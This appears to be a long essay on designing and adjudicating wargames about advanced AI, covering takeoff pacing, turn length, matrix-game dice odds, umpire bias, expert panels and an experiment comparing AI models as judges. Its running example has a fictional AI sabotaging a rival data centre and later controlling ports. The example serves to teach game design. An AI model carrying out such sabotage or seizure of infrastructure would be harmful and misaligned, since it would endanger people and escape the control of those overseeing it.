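
Four years (48 months) of ordinary progress would take nearly ten months at a constant multiplier of 5 and about two at 25. The multiplier rises between the milestones, and their simulation gives a median time of 0.3 years. An umpire can imitate this by raising the multiplier by the same percentage for each month of ordinary progress, so that it grows from 5 to 25 over the 48 months. If the umpire updates it continuously, the step takes 4.8 months. If the umpire updates it only between turns, longer turns slow the takeoff, even with the same rule and starting figures. The step takes about five and a half months with monthly turns and more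 than seven with six-month turns.

### Turn length

Turn length also determines how often players can react. At a multiplier of 10, a six-month turn covers 60 months of ordinary progress and gives each team one chance to respond. Six one-month turns cover the same progress but give each team six chances. A designer who chooses six-month turns, even if only for convenience, is therefore assuming that governments will not react during five years' worth of AI research.

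Published games differ widely in how much time each turn covers. Turns in the original Intelligence Rising each covered two years, according to CSER, and later versions still held an American election every two turns. The 2019 rules allowed each team two policy actions per turn, which gives a president four in a whole term. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* lists slow, reactive government policy among the game's recurring patterns. The rules may contribute to that pattern, since a team that can act only twice in two years has little opportunity to behave otherwise, though real governments may well behave the same way.

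Very short turns, by contrast, can let slow actions finish too soon. A team that issues new orders every month may agree a treaty in turn two and inspect data centres in turn three, which no real government could do. The designer can prevent this by giving slow actions a duration in calendar time, such as six months for a treaty and two years for a new data centre. The multiplier applies to AI research and shouldn't shorten these durations unless the designer has a separate reason to think AI would shorten them.

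As a compromise, designers can shorten the turns as research speeds up, so that each contains about 12 months of progress at the ordinary pace. Turns would last six months at a research-speed multiplier of 2, three months at 4 and one month at 12. The umpire can also stop the clock partway through a turn if something happens that a government would notice. The length of the session also limits how much time the game can cover. A four-hour game with half-hour rounds has at most eight turns, which cover eight months if each turn is a month and 16 years if each is two years.

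### Why Intelligence Rising ran fast

The designers of Intelligence Rising set AI progress faster than their own median forecasts. They wanted players to leave thinking that AI might advance faster than expected, and did not mean the pace as a prediction. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* gives a second, practical reason in a footnote. If advanced AI arrives within a few turns, the world around it still looks fairly familiar. If it arrived 30 years into the game's timeline, the game would need invented governments, alliances and wars before the players could discuss AI.

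The designers later found, to their chagrin, that the sped-up version was closer to events than their real forecasts. They also judged their 2020 technology tree a surprisingly reasonable model of progress up to 2024. These are the designers' assessments of their own game, and they cover only the years before AI was doing much AI research. Still, they show that a designer's median forecast isn't a neutral default. If the designers had used theirs, nobody would have accused them of exaggerating, but the game would have been less accurate.

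### The pace taken from AI 2027

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the group's exercise starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The group chose this date because it considers later parts of the scenario much less predictable and expects governments to consider extreme measures only after that point. In the version of the scenario where the race continues, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement of a 2026 session by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, sets each turn at one to three months, so nine months of takeoff fit into an afternoon.

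Most of the group's first 30 or so runs ended with superintelligence. This is weak evidence about how a real race would end, because the game's timetable already led toward that outcome.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. By summer 2026 the forecast timelines had shortened slightly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that real progress has been about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. The exercise's start date has also moved, to January 2028 in the Montréal session.

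The forecasters' 2026 update added the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. An umpire can include this delay by withholding the leader's gains until it finishes a training run, so that its AI improves in jumps every two or three months. The update also made clear that the forecasters' dates assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Players in a wargame may decide to slow it down, so a timetable based on these dates should be a starting point that their decisions can delay.

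The takeoff in the exercise is also faster than one of its authors thinks likely. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow full coding automation within a year, and 60 per cent within three years.

### Evidence from 2026

A game that starts in the present needs a multiplier for today's AI, and estimates of how much AI speeds up even coding range widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a study in which METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees estimated about 4, which is probably too high. Kokotajlo estimates 2.

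Kokotajlo then assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. Coding would be 3 times as fast after five months, 5 times after ten and 17 times after twenty. It would reach 20 times, Kokotajlo's threshold for full automation, in spring 2028. A designer can use this sequence for the years before a takeoff, but first has to convert coding speed into research speed. If coding is half of research, doubling its speed makes research only 1.33 times as fast.

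*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best direct test of whether AI can also decide what research to do. It has eight open-ended problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as choosing which web pages to train a language model on. The AI under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI wrote the code and ran the experiments every time. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same problems, conditions and coding AI to 24 human experts, with at least two on each problem, and kept the best human attempt.

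Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was the best of the 20 models. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time to reach the same score, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37. This ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of each model's final result, however long it took. That quality has doubled every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. An umpire could therefore take from the same experiment a measure that grows sixteenfold in a year or one that grows less than twofold.

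The 2.3 covers only the choice of experiments on a fixed problem. It leaves out coding and the choice of problem, so it is not a research speed multiplier. The tasks were also small and easy to score. When the experimenters hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few tasks this could be chance. On the other hand, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's, and a company could spend the difference on more thinking. The finding justifies a game in which AI directs much of the leader's research by 2027 or 2028, but the umpire can't work out from it how much faster the whole company would go.

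### The dispute over a fast takeoff

Forecasters disagree about what happens once AI does nearly all the research. Under the feedback rule, they are disagreeing about how much more research each doubling of the multiplier needs than the last. The doublings speed up only if each needs less than twice as much. Suppose the multiplier takes four months to double, so research now goes twice as fast. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next takes three months, the one after takes two and a quarter, and they keep speeding up until something else runs out. If each needs four times as much, the next takes eight months and the one after takes 16, so the takeoff fizzles.

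In the AI Futures Project's model, the outcome depends mostly on whether AI gets better at choosing experiments faster than new ideas get harder to find. Further coding improvements matter less and less because the company runs short of chips for experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own growth rate into this model with Kokotajlo's settings, the share of simulations in which better experiment choice was enough to make the doublings speed up rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that research at large companies improves at the same rate as work on a single chip.

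They also tried a model by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, in which progress sustains itself if research effort rises by roughly 17 per cent for each point on an index of AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated a rise of about 9 per cent. Adding better experiments makes progress self-sustaining across most of the plausible range, but only in a company where AI runs everything. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, progress sustains itself in only half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of the budget. A designer who expects companies to keep people in charge of research therefore has a reason to choose slower growth in AI capabilities.

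Sceptics doubt that the very high multipliers are achievable. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* breaks a 2,500-fold speed-up, close to the figure for superintelligence in *AI 2027*, into four parts. AI would have to choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of all experiments, and use 25 times less computing power per experiment. Any one of these would be remarkable. Because the four gains multiply, halving each of them cuts the speed-up to about 156-fold.

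Novelty is another point of dispute, since minor improvements to known methods may run out. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the result is not strong support for a slow takeoff.

### Running a slow version and a fast one

Evidence from 2026 makes a fast takeoff more plausible than it looked a year earlier, but it doesn't justify building a game on that assumption alone. Designers should run at least a slow version and a fast one, and keep everything else the same, including the cards, the injects and the odds for each action.

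The two cases from the dispute work well as settings. Both versions start with a multiplier of 3 that doubles after four months, so the first few turns are identical. In the fast version, each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. The multiplier reaches 48 within a year, and the leader makes about 150 months of ordinary progress in that year. In the slow version, each further doubling needs four times as much research as the last, so the multiplier stays at 6 from the fifth month to the end of the year, and the leader makes 60 months of progress. That is still much faster than anything players have experienced, so a designer who doubts that AI will speed up research much should add a third version with a constant multiplier of 2.

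Players shouldn't know which version of the game they are in, because real governments won't know how fast AI capabilities will grow. If there is time for only one session, two groups can play at once in separate rooms, with the same briefing but different rates of AI progress.

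## Matrix games and settling actions by argument and odds

The umpire can use rules for pace to determine how strong the American AI is in turn three, but not whether the attack on the Chinese data centre works, and no rulebook will cover every order like it. In a matrix game, the players state what they want to happen, argue about whether it would, and usually roll dice for the result.

Chris Engle, a game designer, invented the matrix game in 1988. The "matrix" is the scenario, a set of information about the game's world with blanks that players fill in as they go. In Engle's shortest version, anyone may say what happens next, and any player who dislikes it can demand a roll of two dice. If the total is 7 or more, the event happens and nobody can alter it; otherwise, it doesn't happen and can't happen later in the game. In a common longer version, a player states an action, a result and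 three reasons, and a referee sets the number to roll.

*Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020) gives a fuller procedure for professional use. Tom Mouat, a British Army major, has run these games since the year Engle invented them.

### One action from start to finish

In Mouat's version, the order against the data centre would go like this:

1. The American team states one action and an effect that people can check afterwards. Its AI breaks into the site's cooling controls, and no AI training takes place there for a month.
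2. The team gives its reasons. The AI found a flaw in the cooling software last turn, the site runs that software, and few engineers work there at night.
3. The other players say why it might fail. The Chinese team points out that it disconnected the cooling controls from the internet two turns ago.
4. The umpire or the players set the odds. If nobody can think of a reason against the action, it succeeds without a roll.
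5. The American player rolls. Mouat likes to hand over the dice because it makes the player think about who is taking the risk.
6. The umpire narrates the result and uses the arguments to explain it. If the attack fails, the disconnected controls are the obvious cause.
7. The umpire writes the result on a board or marks it on a map. It is now an established fact, which players can cite as a reason in later turns until another action changes it.

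A team gets one action a turn, because part of the insight comes from seeing what the team prioritizes. The team can't use its action to make another player agree to something. If the American team wants Beijing to accept inspections, it has to ask the person playing Beijing.

Umpires also need to notice when an objection is about an action's consequences rather than its chance of success. "China would retaliate" is not a reason for the break-in to fail, so Mouat treats a player who says this as having accepted that the action works, and moves the discussion on to how good the result is. This will come up often in an AGI game, because many of the best objections to using a powerful AI are about what happens afterwards.

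Mouat's procedure needs two changes for AGI games, the first of which is a way to keep more actions secret. Players normally argue in the open, so the American team would have to announce its software flaw in front of the people who could repair it. Mouat allows secret arguments, which a player writes down and gives to the facilitator, but only for traps and decoys that another player may trigger later. An AGI umpire could hear the order in private, ask a few neutral people for the odds, and take the counter-arguments from a list of defences the Chinese team wrote at the start of the turn.

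The designer also has to watch how many teams each side has. Mouat warns against a game about the Baltic in which Russia gets one action a turn and faces seven other countries with one each. An AGI game with an American government, two American companies, a British government and a single Chinese team has the same fault. China will probably lose, and the organisers may attribute the loss to American technology. The simplest solution is to merge teams until the sides are roughly even.

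### Ways to settle the argument

Mouat offers five ways to reach a result once both sides have spoken. The umpire can decide, which keeps the game in line with research but can make players feel that the organisers scripted it. The players can talk until they agree, which is slow, though they may agree on the odds sooner than on the result. A panel of experts can rule if the question is technical. The other two methods produce odds, either by counting arguments or by polling the people in the room.

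Mouat would ask experts whether a hacking attack is possible but not how people will respond to it. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong found that role-play predicted decisions in conflicts better than expert opinion did. An umpire can therefore ask an engineer whether the cooling system would fail, and leave Beijing's reaction to the player representing it.

Some officials refuse to roll dice, which they associate with children's games. For them, Mouat suggests a vote with cards for "agree", "disagree" and "not sure". A vote loses information, because an action that everyone thinks is 60 per cent likely to work gets unanimous support and never fails. Mouat takes many "not sure" votes as a sign that people don't much care about the result, but in an AGI game they may only mean that nobody knows whether the action would work.

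### What one argument is worth on two dice

Mouat uses the name "weighted probabilities" for the method that counts arguments. The player rolls two six-sided dice and needs 7 or more. Each good reason in favour adds one to the total, and each good reason against subtracts one.

| Net arguments | Dice total needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Three against | 10 | 17% |
| Two against | 9 | 28% |
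| One against | 8 | 42% |
| None | 7 | 58% |
| One in favour | 6 | 72% |
| Two in favour | 5 | 83% |
| Three in favour | 4 | 92% |

With no arguments either way, 21 of the 36 possible rolls succeed, which is slightly more than half. Mouat accepts this bias because it keeps the story moving. An umpire who wants an even chance can use a red die and a green die, and count a 7 as a success only if the red one is higher.

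Each net argument for an attack roughly doubles its odds of success. The first raises the chance from 58 per cent (odds of 1.4 to 1) to 72 per cent (2.6 to 1), and the second raises it to 83 per cent (5 to 1). By Bayes' rule, an argument about AGI justifies such an increase if it is about twice as likely to be true when the attack would work as when it wouldn't.

The argument that the American AI writes better code than any human should add nothing to the dice roll, because it is equally true whether the attack succeeds or fails. If the AI's skill matters, the umpire should count it once, in the starting odds. Evidence that the target runs the flawed software is different. If 80 per cent of the sites this AI could shut down run that software, but only 10 per cent of the sites it couldn't shut down do, the target is eight times as likely to run it if the attack would work as if it wouldn't.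 That argument deserves three points on the dice, which raises the chance of success from 58 to 92 per cent.

A strong counter-argument can count for even more. If the cooling controls have no connection to anything outside the building and the Americans have nobody inside, the chance should drop to almost nothing, not to 42 per cent. Mouat lets the facilitator correct for this by counting a compelling reason double, or two or three weak ones as one. An AGI umpire should make these adjustments often, because general claims about how clever the AI is are easy to produce and specific facts about the target are rare.

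The starting figure needs the same care. There is no reason to assume that an attack on a guarded data centre starts with a 58 per cent chance of success. If the capability card gives the AI a 30 per cent chance of entering through a known flaw, the umpire can start with a roll of 9 or more, which is 28 per cent, and adjust it as the players argue. The players can then limit their arguments to how this site differs from the one on the card.

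### Asking everyone for the odds

Mouat used the two-dice method for years but now recommends estimative probability for high-level policy games. After hearing the arguments, each person privately chooses a card with a percentage on it. They all show their cards at once, and the umpire combines the percentages into one.

Suppose six people estimate the chance that the attack on the cooling controls succeeds, and show 20, 30, 40, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. The umpire uses the median, which is halfway between the third and fourth answers, so the chance is 40 per cent; the mean would be 45. The attack succeeds if a roll of percentage dice comes to 40 or less.

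One person can move the median less easily than the mean. If the 80 came from the American player, who wants the attack to work, excluding it lowers the mean from 45 to 38 but leaves the median at 40. Epstein notes that a later version of the guide prefers the median for groups of fewer than about twenty, for much the same reason. Mouat suggests that competitive players may have to abstain from voting on their own actions.

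The umpire should write down all six answers, because the range from 20 to 80 is also a finding. The person who said 20 might be a data centre engineer who expects the staff to switch the pumps to manual control within an hour. The person who said 80 might expect the chips to overheat before anyone notices. If both think the AI will get in easily, they disagree only about the pumps, and the organisers could settle that with a phone call before the next run. A narrow range doesn't prove that a ruling is safe, however. In Epstein's trial with a panel of AI judges, the width of the range did not predict which rulings would differ from the rulebook's.

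Sometimes the median is a figure that nobody believes. If three people say 10 per cent and three say 90, because they disagree about whether the AI can hide inside a guarded network, the median is 50. That is reasonable for a single attempt, but if the American team tries three times and the umpire rolls at 50 per cent each time, the chance of at least one success is 88 per cent. This is too high, because the same camp is presumably right on every attempt. Three attempts give a 27 per cent chance of at least one success if the low estimate is right and make success almost certain if the high one is, which averages 64 per cent. The umpire should therefore toss a coin once, in private, to decide which camp is right about this AI, and use that camp's estimate for the rest of the game.

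### Why the method suits unknown technology

An umpire can run a matrix game about a technology that doesn't exist because setting the odds requires no past results. The handbook of the hobby group Wargame Developments (2019) defends this kind of judgement more generally, arguing that ruling on each situation as a unique event is more realistic than writing down probabilities for every conceivable one. It adds that people who prefer written rules are only trusting the whims of an absent rule writer over those of an umpire in the room. This ignores players' chance to dispute a written rule before play, but the rule writer knows no more about AGI than the people at the table and doesn't know what the teams did last turn.

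The other advantage is that people have to state their assumptions. An umpire who rules alone that the attack fails may never mention believing that the site has spare pumps. In a matrix game, somebody has to say so to get credit for the argument, and others can then ask how they know. The organisers end up with a list of what a group of informed people thought the result depended on.

Mouat also relies on research showing that groups can estimate better than individuals if their members think independently and know different things. That research supports AGI games less well than other kinds of game. The best-known results come from forecasts of elections, wars and prices, where the outcomes were known within months and forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Nobody has been able to check a series of forecasts about what an AGI can do to a data centre. Combining a group's answers will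 still cancel out individual biases, unless the members all share the same one.

### How matrix games go wrong

A fluent player can make a weak case sound strong, especially when few people in the room understand the technology. Mouat finds that players often restate a reason they have already used in the hope of another point. "It never sleeps", "it works at superhuman speed" and "it can run a thousand copies" may all be one argument about how much work the AI can do. The umpire can limit each side to three reasons, merge duplicates, and ask how each reason leads to the result. Reading both lists aloud in the same tone before people choose their cards also helps. Having people choose in private and show their cards together keeps junior participants from copying a senior officer.

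A mistake that everybody shares is harder to catch, because an unopposed action succeeds without a roll. Sentient Futures saw a likely example in its exercise on AI and animal welfare, which was not a matrix game. Several teams tried to use AI tools from one field in another, such as using a system for developing alternative proteins to target advocacy campaigns. The organisers recorded this as confusion between narrow AI and AGI. In a matrix game where every player was equally confused, nobody would have objected. A poll wouldn't help either, because the cards would all show 80 or 90 and the agreement would look like knowledge. The umpire should not let new claims about what an AI can do succeed automatically. One person who knows the subject should have the job of arguing against them, and the organisers should invite at least one guest who thinks the whole scenario is wrong.

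Small steps can also add up to a scenario that nobody would have accepted at the start. For example, the AI might get into a supplier's network in turn one, and in turn two a player cites this as proof that it can enter guarded networks. By turn five, it controls the ports and the players are negotiating with it. Each step sounded reasonable given the one before, but the full sequence is much less likely than any single step. Mouat's rules make this worse in an AGI game because they give a bonus to actions that build on earlier successes and discourage players from reversing those successes.

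To prevent this, the umpire should record each fact as narrowly as the argument that won it. "The AI entered this supplier's network in March through an unrepaired flaw" gives the next player much less to build on than "the AI can break into networks". The umpire should also drop the bonus for an earlier success unless that success makes the new action easier. Mouat ends each turn by asking the players what else would follow from its events, and sometimes has an experienced person argue for unintended consequences. The umpire of an AGI game can also ask whether anyone would have believed this world an hour earlier. If not, the next turn should begin with what the victims, the courts and the engineers have been doing in the meantime.

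The odds look more exact than they are, because "forty per cent" in a report may be the middle of six guesses. Cards with only a few, widely spaced percentages help. Mouat gives two-dice equivalents for only five levels (10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent), and few people can defend a finer distinction about AGI. The umpire should also compare each roll with everyone's estimate and note when some of those estimates would have changed the outcome, so that readers know not to rely much on the result. If the percentage dice show 34 in the example above, the attack succeeds, but it would have failed if the table had adopted the estimate of either of the two most doubtful people.

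### Matrix games about advanced AI

No published matrix game about AGI appears to have a full record of the players' actions, the arguments for and against them, the odds and the results. The published AGI exercises either used other methods or left those details out. Sentient Futures, for instance, describes a donor's attempt to assassinate the US president and the collapse of a pause agreement, but doesn't report what odds anyone gave either event.

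The nearest documented case is the exercise that Epstein used, about the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. It covers the AI agents of that year, not AGI, and its players follow a script. The seven roles include the lab, the investigators, a group of sceptics, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents. They play six turns of a month each, and much of the dispute is over what investigators can prove about why the agents acted as they did. Epstein examined nine games of 42 actions each, with three games, using different dice rolls, for each of three standards of evidence: the agents' own written reasoning, their behaviour alone, or their reasoning backed by a second source.

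Each action comes with reasons for and against it and the player's own estimate of its chance of success. The rules turn that estimate into a target on a twenty-sided die, so a 60 per cent chance becomes 9 or more. They then add one to the roll for each reason in favour and subtract one for each reason against, up to a net change of three, and adjust for the player's resources. In all nine games, a condition on releasing future agents was adopted. In only three games, the lab let outside investigators examine the part of the incident it had kept in-house. In six games, the new agents took up their predecessors' work.

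The record also shows how much a rule that counts arguments can change the odds. Players gave their actions an average 58.5 per cent chance of success, which rose to 74.3 per cent after the adjustments for arguments and resources. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but the rule is flawed. A player who estimates 60 per cent has presumably already considered the reasons for and against, and the rule counts them again. An umpire should ask players for their odds or count their arguments, but not both for the same action.

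## Expert panels, single umpires and AI judges

If a rule counts the same reasons twice, somebody has to notice and correct for this. The designer therefore has to choose who will make rulings as well as how. That could be one umpire, a panel of experts, an AI model, or a mixture.

### The umpire as the dominant player

Downes-Martin (*Adjudication*, 2013) argues that the usual methods become unreliable on new problems where there is little experience or data, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict. The same happens when a game is meant to explore a situation rather than teach officers about one that people already understand. Most AGI games deal with new problems of this kind and are meant to explore them.

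The first of the two main causes Downes-Martin gives is the belief that umpires are impartial controllers. Players can check a ruling on a tank battle against data, but not a ruling about an AI that doesn't exist, so that ruling mostly reflects what the umpire believes. The umpire's rulings are all the players know of the game's world, so they plan their next turn around them, which gives the umpire influence over every team's decisions.

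The second cause is that organisers treat the players' decisions as the main product of the game. If the American team attacks in turn four after the umpire has let three earlier attacks succeed, its decision may reflect the umpire's rulings more than American policy. Downes-Martin would keep the reasoning behind the decision instead. People can later examine a reason such as "We expected to lose our lead by summer", whatever the umpire ruled.

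Umpires can shape a wargame's outcome without meaning to, as one Cold War nuclear game shows. The political scientist Reid Pauly found in the records of American games from the period that senior officials hardly ever used nuclear weapons. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises his account of an exception. The team playing the Soviet Union had filed a pre-emptive strike as a contingency plan, and the strike went ahead although the team never gave the final order. Its players said afterwards that they might not have used the weapons if they had had more time to talk. One member of Pauly's audience thought the controllers should have asked the team first, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. A reader who saw only the result would have counted the strike as a Soviet decision to start a nuclear war.

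Downes-Martin's remedy, as Epstein describes it, is to analyse umpires' behaviour as if they were players. A notetaker would sit with the umpire as well as with each team, and write down the odds the umpire considered, the umpire's reasons and what the umpire expected to happen next. Suppose the notes show that over six turns the umpire gave attacks by AI an average 65 per cent chance of success, and attempts to verify a treaty 35 per cent. The players will have learned that inspections don't work, and by turn five they will have stopped proposing them. Both estimates may be right, but it would be misleading to report that "players lost interest in verification" without giving those two figures.

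The usual reply is that somebody has to use judgement. Turnitsa reached that conclusion even about combat. Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication at the US Naval War College, told the forum that experts who rule freely still apply unwritten rules drawn from their own experience. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, an American research organisation, went further and argued that a game's story is inaccurate mainly because people can't predict their own future decisions, so more precise rulings would hardly make it more accurate.

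Sepinsky's argument defends rough rulings well, but it doesn't answer Downes-Martin. Players' unpredictability scatters the results in all directions, while an umpire who overrates attacks biases every run the same way. Playing more runs under that umpire won't reveal the error.

### Designers who umpire their own game

This problem affects Intelligence Rising, the best-documented AGI game. Its lessons come from three facilitators who also designed the game, wrote the paper about it and share a view of how AI develops. If governments in the game usually react too late, the players may be showing how real governments behave, or the facilitators may expect governments to be slow and rule accordingly. The number of games can't settle this, because the same three people ruled in all 43, even though each had a different group of players.

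Designers make good umpires in some ways. They know why each rule exists, and they can improvise without contradicting what they said earlier. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* accepts that one facilitator can manage most tabletop exercises, but suggests a separate white cell where a game needs objectivity or where players may doubt the facilitator, openly or silently. Silent doubt matters in an AGI game because many players already know that the organisers worry about AI, and a player who thinks the umpire wants a catastrophe may stop trying to prevent one.

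Epstein collects other remedies from wargaming handbooks, including rotating the umpires and having someone argue against their rulings. When rotating umpires, organisers who want to compare conditions should have each umpire run every condition equally often. If one umpire runs all the games with a short American lead and another runs all those with a long one, nobody can tell the effect of the lead from the effect of the umpire.

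A single umpire with few rules can also leave players unsure what they can do. *The Endgame*, by D. Scott Phoenix, had about 40 players and three rounds, and only the game master's discretion limited what a team could attempt. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer who played it in Berkeley, criticizes the game because players couldn't tell what the game master would allow. They didn't know whether building chip factories in Texas took a whole turn, or what would happen if two teams' actions collided. Three people playing "The Public" attempted something like a coup against the US government, and nobody decided the outcome. The designer accepts that Phoenix had to keep the game simple enough to teach quickly, and proposes limiting companies' actions by five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital. The umpire would then no longer have to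 decide whether a company has the resources for an action, and would have more time to judge whether the action works.

### Whose knowledge a ruling needs

No single expert can rule on the attack on the Chinese data centre, because the order raises questions from several fields.

| Question | Who can best answer it |
|---|---|
| Can this AI get into the site's network? | Someone who has run cyber operations, with an AI researcher to explain how the game's AI differs from today's |
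| If it does, will the cooling fail before staff step in? | A data centre engineer |
| How much work does the company lose if the chips stop for a month? | An AI researcher who has managed large training runs |
| Can the company rent or buy replacement capacity? | An economist who knows the chip market |
| What would the Chinese armed forces see, and what could they do about it? | A military planner and a specialist on the Chinese government |

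The umpire should ask each expert only about their own field. Suppose the cyber specialist puts the chance that the attackers get in at 60 per cent, the engineer puts the chance that the cooling then fails at 50 per cent, and the AI researcher puts the chance that such a failure delays training by at least a month at 70 per cent. The attack then has a 21 per cent chance of delaying training by at least a month (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7). If the umpire had asked any one of them about the whole attack, that expert might well have given a figure close to the one for their own part.

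Each expert has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. An AI that can enter a guarded network can probably also feed false readings to the temperature alarms. An engineer who would give an ordinary intruder a 30 per cent chance of stopping the pumps might therefore give the AI 50 per cent.

The experts also differ in how well their experience applies to the scenario. Pumps in 2028 will work much as they do now, so the engineer's knowledge holds. The cyber specialist has experience of human attackers and present-day AI, but not of the system in question. The AI researcher has never seen that system either, yet others in the room will probably defer to the researcher most. Pellegrino similarly suspects that no naval officer can really say how to repel 20 bombers at sea, because their expertise comes from peacetime practice and theories about war.

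A specialist on China should brief the Chinese team before the game and advise the umpire on what China's ministries could do in a month, but the team should still make Beijing's decisions.

Few organisers can bring five experts to an afternoon game. Organisers can collect most of the answers beforehand by asking each expert to correct the capability cards for their field, and keep one or two people available by phone. If only one expert can sit with the umpire, it should be someone from a field the umpire doesn't know. AGI games tend to attract AI researchers, so that expert will often be a cyber or military specialist.

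### Disagreement and the clock

Pellegrino calls disagreement between experts over a ruling "SME-on-SME violence", where SME stands for subject matter expert. At the Naval War College, it occurs mostly between the experts who play and the experts who umpire. The umpires know the whole situation and each team knows only part of it, so a sound ruling can look ignorant to the players. Suppose the American attack achieves nothing because the Chinese company moved its training run to another site last turn. The Americans' cyber expert sees only the failure and concludes that the umpire doesn't understand hacking. Some players lose interest at this point. The umpire can't reveal the move, but can report something the attackers would have noticed. For example, the umpire could say that the AI reached the cooling controls and found the site using very little power.

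If the umpire's advisers disagree, the umpire should first find out which step they disagree about. An AI researcher and an engineer who put the attack's chance of success at 50 and 10 per cent may agree about everything except the pumps, in which case the umpire should use the engineer's figure. If two people in the same field disagree, the umpire can take the middle of their estimates and record both. Sepinsky prefers to let experts debate until they compromise, and trusts the result more when there are more of them and they know the field better. Debate brings out facts that estimates alone leave out, but the experts should still write down their estimates before they talk.

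Time often limits how much of this is possible. In a typical five-day game at the Naval War College, players make two moves a day and umpires have about two hours to rule on each. Players in one large game, Global 14B, submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and just sorting the orders can take a third of the umpires' time. That would leave a lone umpire about seven seconds for each order. The college uses teams of umpires, often grouped by type of warfare, and they turned the 683 orders into 214 pieces of feedback.

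An AGI game is smaller but much faster. Four teams with three orders each produce 12 orders a turn. An umpire with 12 minutes for rulings in a half-hour turn has one minute per order. A panel that spends five minutes on each would need an hour.

### The same actions under four methods

Because an AI judge can rule in seconds, organisers can also use one to measure how much the results depend on who is ruling, which is nearly impossible to do with people. Epstein had different judges rule again on the 378 actions from the nine games about the Hugging Face break-in, keeping the order, arguments and dice rolls the same. Any action that succeeded under one judge and failed under another therefore did so because of the judge.

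The rulings came from rigid, semi-rigid and free adjudication and from a panel. In semi-rigid adjudication, an AI judge made the adjustments within limits. In free adjudication, the judge set the numbers itself and treated the player's stated odds as just another claim. The single judges were Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The panel, an adaptation of estimative probability, consisted of these two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6. Each model ruled separately, and the median was used as the ruling.

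For example, a player gave one action a 60 per cent chance of success, and the twenty-sided die came up 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded with a total of 12. Gemini, ruling freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed. The action's chance of success was in effect 70 per cent under the rulebook and 45 per cent under Gemini. The choice of judge changed the result on any roll from 7 to 11, which is five of the die's twenty faces.

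| Method | Results that differ from the rulebook's, out of 378 | Results that change when the same judge rules again |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 0 | None |
| Semi-rigid, one AI judge | 18 to 20 | 3 to 6% |
| Free, one AI judge | 38 to 47 | 14 to 16% |
| Panel of four AI judges | 40 | Not measured |

The last column is the most useful for a designer. How much freedom the judge had mattered more than which company built it. When Opus 5 ruled freely on the same actions a second time, it reversed 15.9 per cent of the results, against 2.9 per cent when it started from the rulebook. Gemini's figures were 13.5 and 6.1 per cent. Replacing one model with the other changed only about 3 percentage points more of the results than rerunning the same model, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference.

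Some of this consistency was inevitable, since a judge that starts from a fixed number has less room to vary. But under the semi-rigid method, Opus was more consistent than Gemini without simply copying the rulebook. It kept the rulebook's target in only 16 per cent of its rulings, compared with 93 per cent for Gemini.

The panel changed 40 results, or one in nine, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because most of these changes cancelled out, the number of successful actions rose only from 271 under the rulebook to 279 under the panel. An organiser who checked only whether the panel was more generous would have found almost no difference.

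Whether such changes matter depends on how many rulings a finding rests on. The new agents took up their predecessors' work in six games under the rulebook but in all nine under the panel. That finding rests on 15 rulings about a single recurring action, and every judge that Epstein ran twice gave a different count the second time. A condition on releasing future agents was adopted in all nine games the first time each judge ruled, and in eight games in one of the repeats. That finding rests on 190 rulings.

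The panel results also show how combining estimates can go wrong. For one action, the four judges set targets of 14, 11, 17 and 12 and added modifiers of 3, 3, 9 and 6 to the roll. The chances they gave were therefore 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent, so they disagreed less than their targets suggest. Epstein's first version took the median target and the median modifier separately, which paired numbers that no judge had chosen together. The result differed from the median chance in 307 of the 378 rulings. A human panel that uses targets and modifiers can make the same mistake, so each member should state a single percentage.

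The AI judges could say they were unsure, but none ever did. In 1,511 rulings by panel members, the lowest confidence was 56 per cent. Human experts asked about an unfamiliar technology would surely have abstained at times, which would have shown the organisers the limits of the experts' knowledge.

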